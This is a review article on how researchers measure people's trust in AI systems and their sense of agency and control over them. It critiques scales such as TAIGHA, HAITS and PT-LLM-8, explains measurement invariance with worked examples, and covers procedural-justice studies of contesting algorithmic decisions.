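Someone with chest pain who asks a chatbot what to do usually doesn't know who built the model, what data it learned from or how it arrived at its advice. On the Jian scale, they would have to rate whether "the system behaves in an underhanded manner". Kopka, Majeed and colleagues (2026), in *The trust in AI-generated health advice (TAIGHA) scale and short version (TAIGHA-S)*, doubt that people in this position can answer such a question meaningfully, and think that a questionnaire about self-driving cars needs different items from one about medical advice.

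General items also leave out things that matter in some domains. A loan applicant may care most about whether a credit model is fair, and a patient about who can see their records. The Jian scale has no item that mentions fairness and at most one about privacy, depending on how people read "The system provides security". Chatbots add another gap because their users, unlike operators of factory machinery, hold long conversations with them and sometimes confide in them.

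Another problem is that general items are about a whole system, while people often decide about a single output. A patient might trust a chatbot in general and still doubt its advice to stay at home, a difference in what Lee and See call specificity. A hospital that wants to know why patients followed one bad piece of advice learns little from their overall rating of the chatbot.

### Rewording an existing scale

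The easiest way to make a trust scale for AI is to take an old scale and replace "the system" with "the AI". Scharowski and colleagues cite an estimate that more than half of publications on trust in AI modify the original items in a similar way. They also cite evidence that the term used for a technology affects how people perceive and evaluate it. They therefore want researchers to retest a scale after any change of wording, which few do.

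Rewording can affect scores in two ways. People who read "artificial intelligence" may picture something different from people who read "system", and so have a different attitude towards it. Or the new word may change what an item means, so that people with the same attitude give a different rating. Evidence that terminology affects perceptions doesn't show which of these has happened. A researcher could investigate by giving each wording to a random half of the people who use the same software. If scores differed on only one of twelve items, a change in that item's meaning would be the likely cause.

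Rewording a questionnaire mainly makes its results harder to compare with earlier studies. It does little harm within a single experiment, as long as all participants get the same version.

Some reworded items still work together. In *Revisiting Trust in the Era of Generative AI*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2025) included four of the Jian scale's negative items in a new questionnaire, reworded to use "the AI" or "the AI's". All four loaded between .74 and .83 on the same factor, which they called "perceived risk". Others who use these items call it distrust, so the same answers can be reported as measures of different things.

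Hoffman and colleagues had recommended a Trust Scale for Explainable AI, meant for systems that give reasons for their output, but had not tested it. Some members of the Scharowski team tested it in 2023 alongside the Jian scale. The explainable-AI scale performed well once they removed one item. The Jian scale reached acceptable quality only after they removed two items and scored trust and distrust separately. The study was an early step towards scales for AI, but it was an easy test because participants saw an AI system that valued real estate, a low-risk use, and always behaved in a trustworthy way. The study could not show whether scores on either scale would fall for an untrustworthy system.

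### Two scales for medical AI

Kopka and colleagues wrote new items to measure trust in one piece of AI-generated health advice, separately from judgements of how trustworthy the AI is. Their scale, TAIGHA, has five items on trust and five on distrust, some about thoughts and some about feelings. One trust item is "I feel comfortable about following the AI's health advice", and one distrust item is "I think following the AI's advice could pose health risks".

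GPT-4.1, a language model, wrote the first 60 items from the researchers' definitions. Software then converted each item into numbers that represent its meaning and removed items that nearly duplicated others or did not belong clearly to one group, which left 28. Ten experts rated the relevance of those 28, and the researchers dropped 18 of them, mostly because two or more experts thought them irrelevant.

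The main test involved 385 people in the UK. Each read one of 27 realistic descriptions of symptoms and chose between emergency care, an ordinary appointment and looking after the problem at home. They then saw advice from OpenAI's o3, chose again and filled in the questionnaire. A two-factor model, with trust and distrust as separate factors, fitted well on most indices (CFI .98, SRMR .03), with an RMSEA of .07. Alpha was .94 for trust and .93 for distrust.

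For 146 participants, the AI's advice differed from their first choice, so they could switch or keep their own answer. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with switching.

| Score | Correlation with following the advice | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA trust items | .35 | .20 to .49 |
| Jian scale | .24 | .09 to .39 |
| General readiness to trust technology | .07 | −.10 to .23 |
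| TAIGHA distrust items | −.19 | −.34 to −.02 |

Kopka and colleagues present this as evidence that a scale made for the situation explains behaviour better than a general one. The TAIGHA trust items account for about 12% of the variance in switching and the Jian scale for about 6%. The advantage is plausible but uncertain. The two scales correlated .67 in the full sample. If that also holds for these 146 people, a standard test for comparing two correlations from the same respondents gives a p-value of about .09, above the usual .05 threshold.

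The order of the questions also matters, because participants rated the advice after deciding whether to follow it. Someone who had just changed their choice to follow the advice might report feeling comfortable with it to be consistent, and the TAIGHA items are closer to that decision than the Jian items are. A fairer comparison would collect the ratings after people read the advice but before they choose again.

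Kopka and colleagues' scale also does not fully separate trust from trustworthiness. One of its trust items, "The AI provides advice that should lead to better health", is a judgement about the quality of the advice. The trust items overlap heavily, with an average correlation of .75, far above the .15 to .50 that Razin and Feigh suggest. Kopka and colleagues accept that the scale is narrow and say they intended it to be.

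The short form, TAIGHA-S, has two trust items and two distrust items. Its scores correlated .96 with those of the full scale, and its fit was almost perfect (CFI 1.00, RMSEA .00). A close fit is easy to achieve with so few items. Four items have six correlations between them, and the two-factor model adjusts four loadings and the correlation between the factors to match them, which leaves only one degree of freedom for testing the model.

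*Human and AI Trust* (Larasati, De Liddo and Motta, 2025) presents a 16-item scale designed for breadth, with two items on each of eight topics. It is for members of the public who use medical AI. Six topics came from the literature: understandability, technical competence, reliability, helpfulness, personal attachment and faith. A focus group of eight people added two more: whether a credible body has certified the system, and whether users can decide for themselves when to use it and what to do with its advice.

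Seven experts reviewed 40 candidate items, and nine members of the public then explained in their own words what the surviving items meant. These interviews show why developers should test items on the people who will answer them. One person took "appropriate methods" to mean ethical methods, while others took it to mean methods that get the job done or that human professionals use. Someone said the word "vendor" made them think of food. The researchers replaced "vendors" with "companies" but kept "appropriate methods" in the final scale.

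Three hundred people completed the scale after watching a short video of a commercial health app, such as one that checks for skin cancer, and 304 people later completed it after trying prototypes. In the first sample, an eight-factor model fitted well (CFI .987, RMSEA .046) and a one-factor model fitted badly (CFI .836, RMSEA .138), which looks like strong support for eight separate topics.

A further test, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, weakens the case that the questionnaire's topics are distinct. It compares correlations between items on different topics with correlations between items on the same topic. A ratio near 1 means that respondents hardly distinguish the two topics, and .85 is a common upper limit. Five of the 28 pairs of topics exceeded that limit. Reliability and helpfulness had a ratio of .945, and technical competence exceeded the limit with both. Faith exceeded it with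 personal attachment and with institutional credibility. People seem to have judged whether the app works, without distinguishing much between working correctly, working consistently and being helpful.

Larasati and colleagues also report that the scale failed a test of predictive validity, because only three of the 16 items had a statistically significant link with overall trust in a regression that included all 16. This is a weak reason to reject the scale, because items that overlap this much each add little to the others, even if together they predict very well. Individually, the topic scores had correlations of .58 to .85 with overall trust, but the same survey measured overall trust with a single question. Neither result shows whether people would act on the app's advice.

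In one of the faith items, respondents rate whether they believe in the AI system "rather than myself" when they are unsure about a result, and agreement raises the trust score. That may be reasonable for a patient with no medical training, but a hospital that used the scale with its doctors would count their willingness to override their own judgement as a good sign.

### Scales for generative AI

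Sun and colleagues argue that people treat generative AI partly as a tool and partly as a social partner, and that older scales cover only its role as a tool. They collected 63 items from scales for trust in technology, robots and other people, and added nine after interviews and focus groups. Using factor analysis of answers from 1,546 people in China and the United States, they reduced these to the 22 items and four factors of the Human–AI Trust Scale (HAITS).

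| Factor | Items | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Affective trust | 6 | "AI is my close friend" |
| Competence trust | 6 | "I think that AI performs its role very well" |
| Benevolence and integrity | 5 | "I could talk freely to AI and know that AI would want to listen" |
| Perceived risk | 5 | "It is risky to interact with AI" |

The four-factor model also fit a second sample of 1,426 people well (CFI .956, RMSEA .055, SRMR .045), and affective and competence trust correlated at .59. These results are reasonable evidence that people's feelings of closeness to a chatbot are related to their opinion of its abilities but distinct from it. The Jian scale has no items for those feelings.

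High-stakes users may not need the scale's affective items. A radiologist who disagrees that her scan-reading software is a close friend may still trust it, but including her affective scores would lower her total. Anyone who uses this scale in a hospital should therefore report the factors separately or leave the affective one out. The affective items are more relevant to someone who consults a chatbot about their health every evening, since fondness might make them slower to doubt it. Sun and colleagues did not test this. They compared scale scores with how often people said they used generative AI (a correlation of .44) and how important they said it was to them (.59), but not with any decision.

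The PT-LLM-8 covers topics closer to regulators' concerns. Yankouskaya, Barajeeh and colleagues, in *Development and validation of a scale assessing perceived trustworthiness*, based it on TrustLLM, a framework for testing large language models on technical benchmarks. Respondents rate the model they use most from 0 to 10 on eight items, one each for truthfulness, privacy, fairness, safety, robustness, transparency, accountability and compliance with the law.

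The researchers tested the scale on 752 people in the UK. Participants had to use their main model almost daily or rely on it significantly, which excluded anyone who had tried one and given up. This probably raised the scores and narrowed their range.

Alpha was .90, and the researchers conclude that the eight items form a single factor, but the evidence for this is mixed. Exploratory analysis on half of the sample pointed to one dominant factor. In the other half, the one-factor model had a good CFI (.96) but an RMSEA of .09, even after the researchers allowed three pairs of items to correlate beyond what the common factor explains. They argue that RMSEA is often too high for such small models, and they simulated data from their own model to check. 95% of the simulated RMSEA values fell between about .05 and .08. The observed .09 is above that range, so the simulation is, if anything, evidence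 against the model.

A single total score also hides differences that matter in practice. The average rating was 7.9 for performing well across topics and 5.9 for handling personal data securely. If a company improved its model's accuracy but weakened its privacy protections, the total might not change. Yankouskaya and colleagues recommend also looking at individual items, but interpreting them cautiously.

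The scores are harder to interpret for two reasons. Every item begins with "I trust my primary LLM will", although the scale was meant to measure perceived trustworthiness as distinct from trust. Users also have to rate how a company stores their data and whether a model's answers comply with the law, which most have no way to know. Those ratings probably reflect the company's reputation or a general impression of the product.

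### A scale for predictability

For Lee and See, trust rests partly on how a system works. *Perceived System Predictability* (Schuff, Adel and Vu, 2026) measures a related belief, how far users feel able to predict what a system will do. Its six items include "I can tell which responses the system will likely give" and "There is a consistent pattern in the system's behavior". The items form three pairs, which ask whether users have seen enough of the system, whether its behaviour is regular, and how predictable it is overall. The pairs correlated at about .89, so the researchers recommend a single average.

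In the first study, 200 people saw a fictional program sort coloured shapes into two classes. Its five versions differed in how many examples people saw and how consistently the program behaved. The version explained about a quarter of the variance in scores, so people's sense of predictability depended partly on what they had seen.

The second study used a working program that labelled restaurant reviews as positive or negative. Another 200 people studied 20 examples and then predicted how the program would label new sentences. For some of them, the researchers added random noise to the program's calculations. Noise made people's predictions clearly worse, but their perceived-predictability scores did not fall. Schuff and colleagues suggest that people relied on their own reading of each review, which made the program seem familiar. With meaningless shapes, they had no such impression to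 rely on. Each of the two noise levels had only 25 people, so the study could easily have missed a small drop in scores.

Some participants saw a coloured heatmap explaining which words had influenced the program, and others saw the same explanation as a bar chart. The heatmap group felt better able to predict what the program would do, but their predictions were no more accurate.

There was almost no simple correlation (.05) between feeling able to predict the program and predicting it correctly. A modest positive link appeared only in an analysis that controlled for trust, time spent and several other factors. In that analysis, people with higher trust made fewer correct predictions. A bank that asks its loan officers whether they can predict its credit model should therefore also ask them to predict the model's decisions on some applications.

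The scale adds information to a trust score. Its correlation with a trust questionnaire was .56, so many people found the program predictable without especially trusting it, or the reverse. Someone can reasonably trust a program less because they can predict its mistakes.

### What new scales cost

Supporters of general scales reply that every new instrument makes results harder to compare. The field already had dozens of questionnaires before any of these five existed. The new ones differ in their response formats (five, seven or eleven points) and in what they measure, which includes comfort with one piece of advice, closeness, perceived legal compliance and predictability. A reader therefore cannot tell whether an average of 3.7 out of 5 on one shows more trust than an average of 5.4 out of 7 on another.

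Converting scores between scales doesn't solve this. In the TAIGHA study, TAIGHA trust scores had a correlation of .67 with Jian scale scores, so the two share about 45% of their variance. Estimating a person's TAIGHA trust score from their Jian score would give a typical error of √(1 − .67²), or about .74 of a standard deviation. Guessing the average for everyone would give an error of 1 standard deviation, so the conversion removes only about a quarter of the error.

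The domain scales are also less specific than a reader would expect from their names. Only four of the ten TAIGHA items mention health. The other six, such as "I feel positive about relying on the AI's advice", would suit financial advice unchanged. None of the 16 items for medical AI mentions illness, medicine or doctors, and Larasati and colleagues suggest that the scale might work for AI systems in general. If so, much of what these researchers gained came from better items, and a general scale could achieve the same gains.

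Many researchers use neither a general nor a specialised scale and write their own questions, usually without much testing, as Scharowski and colleagues note. Kopka and colleagues designed their short form partly to replace such questions in health research. Either kind of scale is better than home-made questions because other researchers can at least reuse it.

A hospital could use both the S-TIAS, which has three items, and the TAIGHA short form, which has four. Patients could answer both in about a minute. The hospital could compare the S-TIAS scores with those from other studies and use the TAIGHA scores to see how patients felt about a particular piece of advice.

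### How an item can create a false difference

Both sides need to show that their items work in the same way for the people or systems they compare. This is measurement invariance. In the usual factor model, the expected answer to an item is

answer = intercept + loading × trust

The loading is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one point. The intercept is the answer when trust is zero. Two people with equal trust will give different answers if their groups have different intercepts.

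Suppose that radiologists and patients rate the same scan-reading software on four items, and that both groups have a true trust level of 5. Every item has a loading of 0.6 and an intercept of 2 in both groups, except that the item about whether the software is consistent from day to day has an intercept of 0.8 for patients. Patients have seen only one result from the software, so they are reluctant to agree with that item however much they trust the software.

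| Item | Radiologists | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| "I trust the software" | 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.0 | 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.0 |
| "I am confident in the software" | 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.0 | 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.0 |
| "I can depend on the software" | 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.0 | 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.0 |
| "The software is consistent from day to day" | 2 + 0.6 × 5 = 5.0 | 0.8 + 0.6 × 5 = 3.8 |
| Average | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The patients seem to trust the software 0.3 points less, although both groups trust it equally. With 200 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of the difference is 0.1. The false difference is three standard errors, so it would be statistically significant in a normal test. A larger sample would make the hospital more confident in the wrong conclusion.

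Researchers test for this by fitting a series of models to both groups at once, each stricter than the one before:

- Configural invariance means that the same items belong to the same factors in each group.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. If the last item had a loading of 0.2 for patients, a one-point rise in trust would raise their average by 0.5 and the radiologists' by 0.6, so equal changes would look unequal.
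- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too. Comparing the average scores of two groups requires this level, and the example fails it.

Some researchers add strict invariance, which also requires each item's leftover variance to be equal. At each step, they check whether the extra restriction makes the fit noticeably worse. A common rule is that CFI should fall by less than .01 and RMSEA should rise by less than .015.

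The test can miss a difference in intercepts that affects every item. Suppose that patients had an intercept of 0.8 on all four items, perhaps because they avoid high ratings in general. Their average would be 3.8, the same as that of a group with a trust level of 3 and normal intercepts (2 + 0.6 × 3). The statistics cannot distinguish these explanations, so the scale would pass and the patients would seem much less trusting than they are. This matters most for comparisons between countries, where people may differ in how readily they choose the ends of a scale.

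### Which scales researchers have tested, and where

| Scale | Items | Main samples | Groups tested for invariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAIGHA | 10, or 4 in the short form | 385 people in the UK | None |
| 16-item medical scale | 16 | 300 and 304 online workers | None among the reported tests |
| HAITS | 22 | 1,546 and 1,426 people in China and the US | Men and women; China and the US |
| PT-LLM-8 | 8 | 752 people in the UK | Men and women |
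| Perceived System Predictability | 6 | 200 and 200 people in the US, the UK and Australia | None among the reported tests |

For the PT-LLM-8, CFI barely changed across the configural (.957), metric (.956), scalar (.957) and strict (.955) models, so men's and women's averages are comparable as far as this test can show. But the configural model had an RMSEA of .105, well above the usual limits. The later restrictions barely worsened a model that already fitted poorly by that index.

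HAITS is the only one of the five with a test across countries. Sun and colleagues had the items translated into the other language and back again. The four factors and the loadings held in both countries, but some of the intercepts did not, so the researchers let those intercepts differ between the countries (partial invariance). Researchers can then compare trust levels if their model makes this adjustment and enough items are unaffected, but they can't compare raw averages, which still include the shifted items. The paper's conclusion that the scale is invariant across cultures is therefore too broad.

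Some of the apparent difference between the countries may also come from who answered. In the second sample, the Chinese participants were on average ten years younger than the Americans, and 68% of them were women, compared with 52% of the Americans. They also came from a different online panel. Sun and colleagues report that Americans were less likely to belong to the group with high trust and low perceived risk. For several other groups, their results and discussion sections contradict each other on which country had more members. A bank with customers in both countries should not use these figures to decide where people trust its chatbot more.

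None of the five papers reports testing a scale across kinds of AI system, though such a test would bear most directly on the dispute. Supporters of domain scales predict that people interpret a word such as "reliable" differently for a diagnostic tool and a credit model. Researchers could give the Jian scale to users of both and compare the loadings and intercepts. If these were similar for nearly all the items, there would be little reason to write a new scale for each domain. If they differed for many items, existing comparisons between domains would be in doubt, and those items would show which questions to write separately for medicine and for lending.

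## The case for measuring agency and perceived control separately

Supporters of separate measures argue that even a perfect trust scale could not replace a measure of control. For example, a patient can completely trust scan-reading software but have no say in whether the hospital uses it, while the hospital's safety lead can distrust the same software but be able to switch it off within a minute. The patient would score high on a trust scale and the safety lead would score low, but neither score would show how much control the person feels.

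One reason to measure perceived control separately from trust is that trust concerns what the system will do, while perceived control concerns what the person can do. Under Mayer and colleagues' definition, trust does not depend on control. None of the twelve statements in the Jian trust scale is about stopping, overriding or contesting a system.

The difference also affects what a hospital should do. If patients distrust the software and feel unable to object to it, a right to a second reading might help. If they distrust it but already feel able to object, the hospital should look at the software's errors first. Some trust scales hide this difference by counting control as part of trust. Larasati and colleagues' medical scale, for example, covers whether users can decide for themselves when to use the AI.

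Perceived control and trust can affect each other even if they are distinct. *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 450 Americans used an AI agent that spoke for them in a group chat and, in some versions, drew on their personal information. The agent asked for approval before every message, only when it detected something sensitive, or never, depending on the version. Participants then answered four questions about control and the twelve Jian items about trust. People who felt more in control also trusted the agent more (a path coefficient of .42). The researchers conclude that control raises trust, which would be a good reason to measure both. But participants reported both in the same survey, so trusting the agent may instead have led people to give higher control ratings.

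### Older questionnaires

Julian Rotter's locus of control scale, published in 1966, distinguishes people who think outcomes depend on their own actions from people who attribute them to luck, fate or powerful others. Respondents choose one statement from each of 29 pairs. One pair offers "What happens to me is my own doing" and a statement about lacking control over the direction of one's life. The scale measures beliefs about life in general, so a radiologist's score should stay about the same whichever software her hospital buys. Differences in scores could help explain why two radiologists feel differently about the same software.

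Autonomy scales from Edward Deci and Richard Ryan's self-determination theory measure whether people experience their actions as freely chosen. The widely used Basic Psychological Need Satisfaction and Frustration Scale has four items on autonomy satisfaction and four on autonomy frustration. A typical item is "I feel a sense of choice and freedom in the things I undertake". Autonomy differs from control. A patient who gladly leaves a decision to her doctor gives up control but still acts autonomously. A radiologist can control every click and still lack autonomy, because she resents that her department makes her use the software. The standard items are again about life in general, although researchers have written versions for particular settings, such as work.

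Perceived behavioural control, from Icek Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour, concerns one specific action. The researcher specifies the action and its circumstances, then asks whether respondents feel capable of it and whether it is up to them. The safety lead might rate "I am confident that I could switch off the software during a night shift" and "Whether I switch off the software is up to me". Her answers might differ if she knows how to switch it off but needs a director's permission. Of the older approaches, this one fits an overseer best, but researchers must write new items for each study, which makes results hard to compare.

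### The Sense of Agency Scale

In *The Sense of Agency Scale*, Tapal, Oren and colleagues (2017) set out to measure people's general belief that they are the agents of their own actions, separately from whether they get what they want. They wrote 36 statements and cut them to 13, partly based on answers from 236 students in Haifa. Six statements express agency ("I am in full control of what I do") and seven express its absence ("My actions just happen without my intention").

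The researchers expected one factor but settled on two, a sense of positive agency and a sense of negative agency, which correlated at only −.39. So people who reject "I feel like I am a remote controlled robot" do not always claim to be in full control. Some of the separation may come from the negative wording alone.

Tapal and colleagues dropped two items that had loaded on both factors and tested the remaining eleven in a second sample of 408 Israeli adults. The two-factor model had a good RMSEA (.054) but a CFI of .83, far below the usual .95. They argue that CFI is uninformative here because the items correlate so weakly that the baseline model, which assumes no correlation, is not very wrong. This is a fair defence, but the weak correlations also mean that the items have little in common. McDonald's omega was between .75 and .80 for the two factors across both samples.

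The team also retested 91 of the students after two months and found correlations of .78 for positive agency and .74 for negative agency. These latent correlations estimate what the figures would be without measurement error. If reliability was the same both times, multiplying them by the reliabilities in the first sample (.78 and .76) gives raw-score correlations of about .61 and .56. Later validations describe retest reliability as moderate.

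| Version | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| French: Hurault, Broc and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring the Sense of Agency* | 517 people | Same two factors, after the researchers removed some items with weak loadings |
| German: Bart, Wenke and Rieger (2023), in *A German translation and validation of the sense of agency scale* | Adults in a validation study | Same two factors; moderate retest reliability |
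| Japanese: Xu, Legaspi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring general sense of agency* | 8,237 people | Same two factors |
| Turkish: Çakmak, Uygun and colleagues (2026), in *A Turkish translation and validation of the Sense of Agency Scale (SoAS-TR)* | 316 people, 85 of them retested after two weeks | Same two factors; moderate retest reliability |

The scale measures more than locus of control. Tapal and colleagues found that a belief that outside forces determine outcomes correlated −.35 with positive agency and .33 with negative agency, so the measures share only about a tenth of their variance. Çakmak and colleagues found that negative agency helped to predict depressive symptoms and obsessive-compulsive traits after they accounted for locus of control and self-efficacy (confidence in one's own abilities). This finding supports using the scale in psychiatry, but it isn't evidence about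 how people feel when they work with a machine.

The Sense of Agency Scale is about a person's life, so its scores should be stable, whereas scores on a questionnaire about a system should change when the system does. Researchers have nevertheless borrowed from the scale to study particular machines. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025), a study of household robots, used six items "inspired by" it. Borrowing items is reasonable, but the retest results and the two factors apply only to the original scale, so researchers have to test the new items separately.

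### Scales for AI and autonomous technology

In *Perceived Loss of Autonomy and Personal Control*, Chen, Slade and colleagues (2026) developed separate scales for loss of autonomy and loss of control, which earlier research had treated as one. They then surveyed separate samples about self-driving cars and automated shopping systems. Perceived loss of control had more influence for driving, which people mostly do to get somewhere. Perceived loss of autonomy stood out for shopping, which the researchers treat as personally meaningful.

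This reversal would be hard to explain if both scales measured the same thing, although differences between the two samples may have contributed to it. The finding also suggests that patients' concerns will depend on the medical task. Finding a tumour is a practical task, and patients may mainly want to know that someone can correct a mistake. Choosing between surgery and radiotherapy depends on what a patient values, so loss of autonomy may matter more there. Studies of driving and shopping cannot establish whether this prediction is true.

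In marketing research, *Cooperation or Competition* (2023), a conference paper by Voyer, Sangle-Ferriere and colleagues, describes customers and AI as sharing tasks, resources, inputs and decisions in a kind of competitive collaboration. *The measurement of perceived shared agency in customer–artificial intelligence interactions* (2025), by the same researchers, presents a scale developed with surveys and experiments. They report that it is reliable and valid. People who perceived more shared agency were more willing to use and buy AI-powered services. How much the AI seemed to contribute affected this link, but how much control it seemed to have did not.

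Intention to buy is a sensible test for a marketing scale but a poor one for a scale used to assess oversight. A loan applicant does not choose the bank's credit model. A hospital cannot assume that a radiologist who feels she shares agency with the software is supervising it well, because she may have handed over the part of the work she was supposed to check.

Three other scales cover neighbouring ideas:

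- Rochi, Rauschnabel and colleagues, in *Technology paternalism*, measure the feeling that technology treats its user as a parent treats a child. Their three factors are limiting, overruling and welfare. Overruling is the most relevant to operators of systems that can override them.
- Jayasankar and Navamani (2026), in *An Autonomy Paradox*, developed a scale for workers whose manager is an algorithm. Its factors include control over how the system matches workers with jobs, over the work itself, and over ratings. The control in question is the control that the system has over the worker, so a high score is roughly the opposite of feeling in control.
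- *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) presents two scales tested in three studies with 409 people. One has separate subscales for a person's own contribution and the partner's. Contribution is not control either, since an operator can do most of the work on terms that the software sets.

The term "perceived agency" adds to the confusion because it has more than one meaning. The scale described in *Perceived Agency (PA) Scale* (HRI Scale Database, 2024) measures how much agency a machine appears to have, with items such as "has goals" and "acts with purpose". *Perceived Agency During Agent-Avatar Control Transitions in Virtual Reality* (2026) uses the term for the impression that a human, not a computer program, is controlling a virtual character. A hospital that searched for a perceived agency scale for its radiologists could easily pick one that rates the software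 instead of the radiologists' own sense of agency.

### Control for people subject to a decision

A rejected loan applicant has not operated the AI system, so most of these questionnaires make little sense for her. Research on procedural justice, the fairness of the process behind a decision, offers better questions. In the 1970s, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker studied how people judge ways of settling disputes. They distinguished process control, which is influence over the evidence (such as being able to explain a missed payment), from decision control, which is influence over the result.

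Jason Colquitt's organisational justice scale, published in 2001, has separate items for how far respondents could express their views and whether they had influence over the outcome. These are two of its seven items on procedures. A third covers whether respondents could appeal, and the other four cover consistency, bias, accurate information and ethical standards. The full scale has 20 items in four groups, which cover the fairness of outcomes, procedures, personal treatment and the information people receive. Colquitt validated it with university students and employees of a car-parts manufacturer, and four factors fitted the answers better than two or three. Researchers fill in the decision they are studying, so the items can apply to a loan or a job application.

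An average over all seven items is therefore a poor measure of control. If applicants rate an algorithm 5 out of 5 for consistency, 4 each for lack of bias, accuracy and ethics, and 1 each for voice, influence and appeal, its average is 20/7, or about 2.9. A human committee rated 3 on six items and 2 on the seventh gets the same average. A bank that wants to measure control should report the voice, influence and appeal items separately, and test whether those three work together as a scale.

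The scale has another limitation for people who feel wronged. Colquitt (2015) notes that it measures how far an organisation follows rules of justice, but not how far the organisation breaks them. An applicant who had no chance to send documents and one whose documents the bank threw away could both give the lowest rating for voice.

Several experiments vary these kinds of control directly. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) summarises the earlier ones. Applicants rated fully algorithmic hiring as less fair than hiring with human involvement. People in a loan scenario valued being able to contest a decision, and rejected borrowers cared more about the type and speed of a review than about who carried it out. These earlier studies held the system's accuracy fixed, so they could not show whether people wanted control for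 its own sake or as protection against mistakes.

Wang and colleagues varied both. They showed 1,919 American job seekers eight pairs of hiring systems whose features varied independently, and asked which system in each pair they would rather have evaluate them. The table shows how much each feature raised the probability that people chose a system.

| Change to the system | Rise in the probability of choosing it (percentage points) |
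|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 |
| AI screens first and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 25.7 |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% of qualified applicants | 28.5 |
| A human re-reviews rejections on appeal | 15.6 |
| Applicants can ask for a human from the start | 12.9 |
| Applicants get a meaningful explanation | 12.8 |
| An independent body audits the system for bias | 6.8 |

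The value people placed on an appeal did not rise with the number of errors, as it should have if they wanted an appeal only to correct errors. The researchers had decided in advance to treat any change of less than 5 points between the 10% and 30% error rates as negligible. The change in the appeal's value met this criterion, even with a stricter limit of 3 points.

If an appeal were valuable only because it corrects mistakes, it should be worth three times as much at a 30% error rate as at 10%. With an average value of 15.6 points, it would be worth 7.8 points at the low rate and 23.4 at the high one, a rise of 15.6. The test rules out a rise of more than 5 points, so on this simple model error correction can account for at most about a third of the appeal's value.

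Another possible explanation is that participants, who saw that an appeal was available but not how well it worked, assumed that a company with a bad screening system would also handle appeals badly. They were also choosing between descriptions, and nobody had rejected them. Still, a more accurate system did not make the appeal less attractive. This is good evidence for asking about control separately, since a trust score that rose with accuracy could hide an unmet demand for recourse.

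An explanation is no substitute for control in this sense. *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2023) argues that explanations may fail to give people a voice if they cannot contest the decision. A bank that asked applicants only whether they understood a rejection would not learn whether they felt they had a voice. Having a voice is also different from having influence. Wang and colleagues cite research in which people judged a process fairer when they could speak, even if it was too late to change the result. Such findings raise the possibility that people feel in control when they are not.

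### What researchers ask under these names

Many studies use neither an established control scale nor a justice scale. Researchers write or adapt a few questions and call the result "control" or "agency". The following examples are all from 2025 and 2026:

| Study | Name of the measure | Items | What they ask about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Perceived control | 4 | Who can get personal information, and how the AI uses and reveals it |
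| Xie and Qi (2026), in *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* | Perceived control | 4 | Steering a social media feed, and whether the feed matched expectations and intentions |
| Xie and Qi's second measure | Sense of agency | 3 | Understanding recommendations, exploring actively and influencing what appears |
| Ma, Jazmati and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT, what am I missing?* | Decision agency | 3 | Controlling how work proceeds, choosing what to use and feeling constrained |
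| *AI instructional agent improves student's perceived learner control and learning outcome* (2025) | Perceived learner control | 4 | Control over learning with an AI or a human teacher |

The first two measures share a name but little else. Zhang and colleagues found that people whose agent sought approval only for sensitive messages felt more in control than people who approved every message. The items were all about personal information, and someone can approve every message and still doubt that they control who gets their data. The study does not show whether the first group felt less able to direct the conversation, because no item covered this.

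Xie and Qi compared an AI that opened a conversation about a person's feed and offered options with one that waited for the person to write first. Ratings of agency were much higher when the AI spoke first (5.43 against 4.07 out of 7), while ratings of control hardly differed (5.14 against 4.89). The researchers conclude that the AI's initiative did not make people feel less in control. But each group had only 14 people, and the published figures give a 95% confidence interval for the difference in control from about −0.5 to 1.0, so the AI's initiative could still have lowered perceived control by half a point.

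One of the three agency items, "I understood why the system recommended this content", concerns understanding. The AI that spoke first also described people's browsing habits to them, which probably raised this rating directly. This item is unlikely to explain the whole difference in agency, because it would have had to rise by about 4.1 points on a seven-point scale if the other two had not changed. Publishing the average for each item would show how much this one contributed.

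Ma and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, in which 800 people prepared for a humanitarian negotiation with no AI, with a chatbot, with a finished AI analysis, or with an analysis they built in conversation with an AI. Average scores for decision agency were between 5.04 and 5.12 out of 7 in all four groups. Psychological ownership, the feeling that the work is one's own, was lower with AI than without it (by 0.42 standard deviations), and lower with the two structured analyses than with the chatbot.

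The flat "decision agency" scores may be accurate, because people in every group could decide what to use and what to ignore. But the name is misleading, because the items are closer to control over a process than to Kong's decision level of agency, which is about originating one's own decisions. Ma and colleagues count the item closest to Kong's idea, on whether the preparation reflected the participant's own reasoning, as ownership. So AI may have reduced agency in Kong's sense while the "decision agency" score stayed the same.

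Researchers often have a good reason for writing their own items. The *AI instructional agent* trial found no validated scale that suited both AI and human teachers. After data collection, it kept four items that formed a single factor, with loadings from .71 to .87. These loadings show that answers to the four items are correlated, but a discriminant test is needed to establish whether the items measure control or general satisfaction with the lesson.

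### Can agency and control items be told apart?

*Shaping AI's Beliefs Before It Generates* (Wang and Pushkarna, 2026) reports a correlation of .95 between agency and control, which looks like strong evidence that they are the same. The study tested a tool that lets people correct an AI's assumptions before it makes a picture, story or video. Participants rated the tool as a whole and four of its features for their effect on agency, control, ownership and authorship.

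The .95 correlation is between eight people's average agency ratings and their average control ratings. With so few people, a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about .74 to .99. A correlation between averages also reflects general enthusiasm, because someone who likes the tool will tend to rate it highly on everything. In the same analysis, agency correlated .94 with authorship, the willingness to take public credit for the work, which few people would consider identical to agency.

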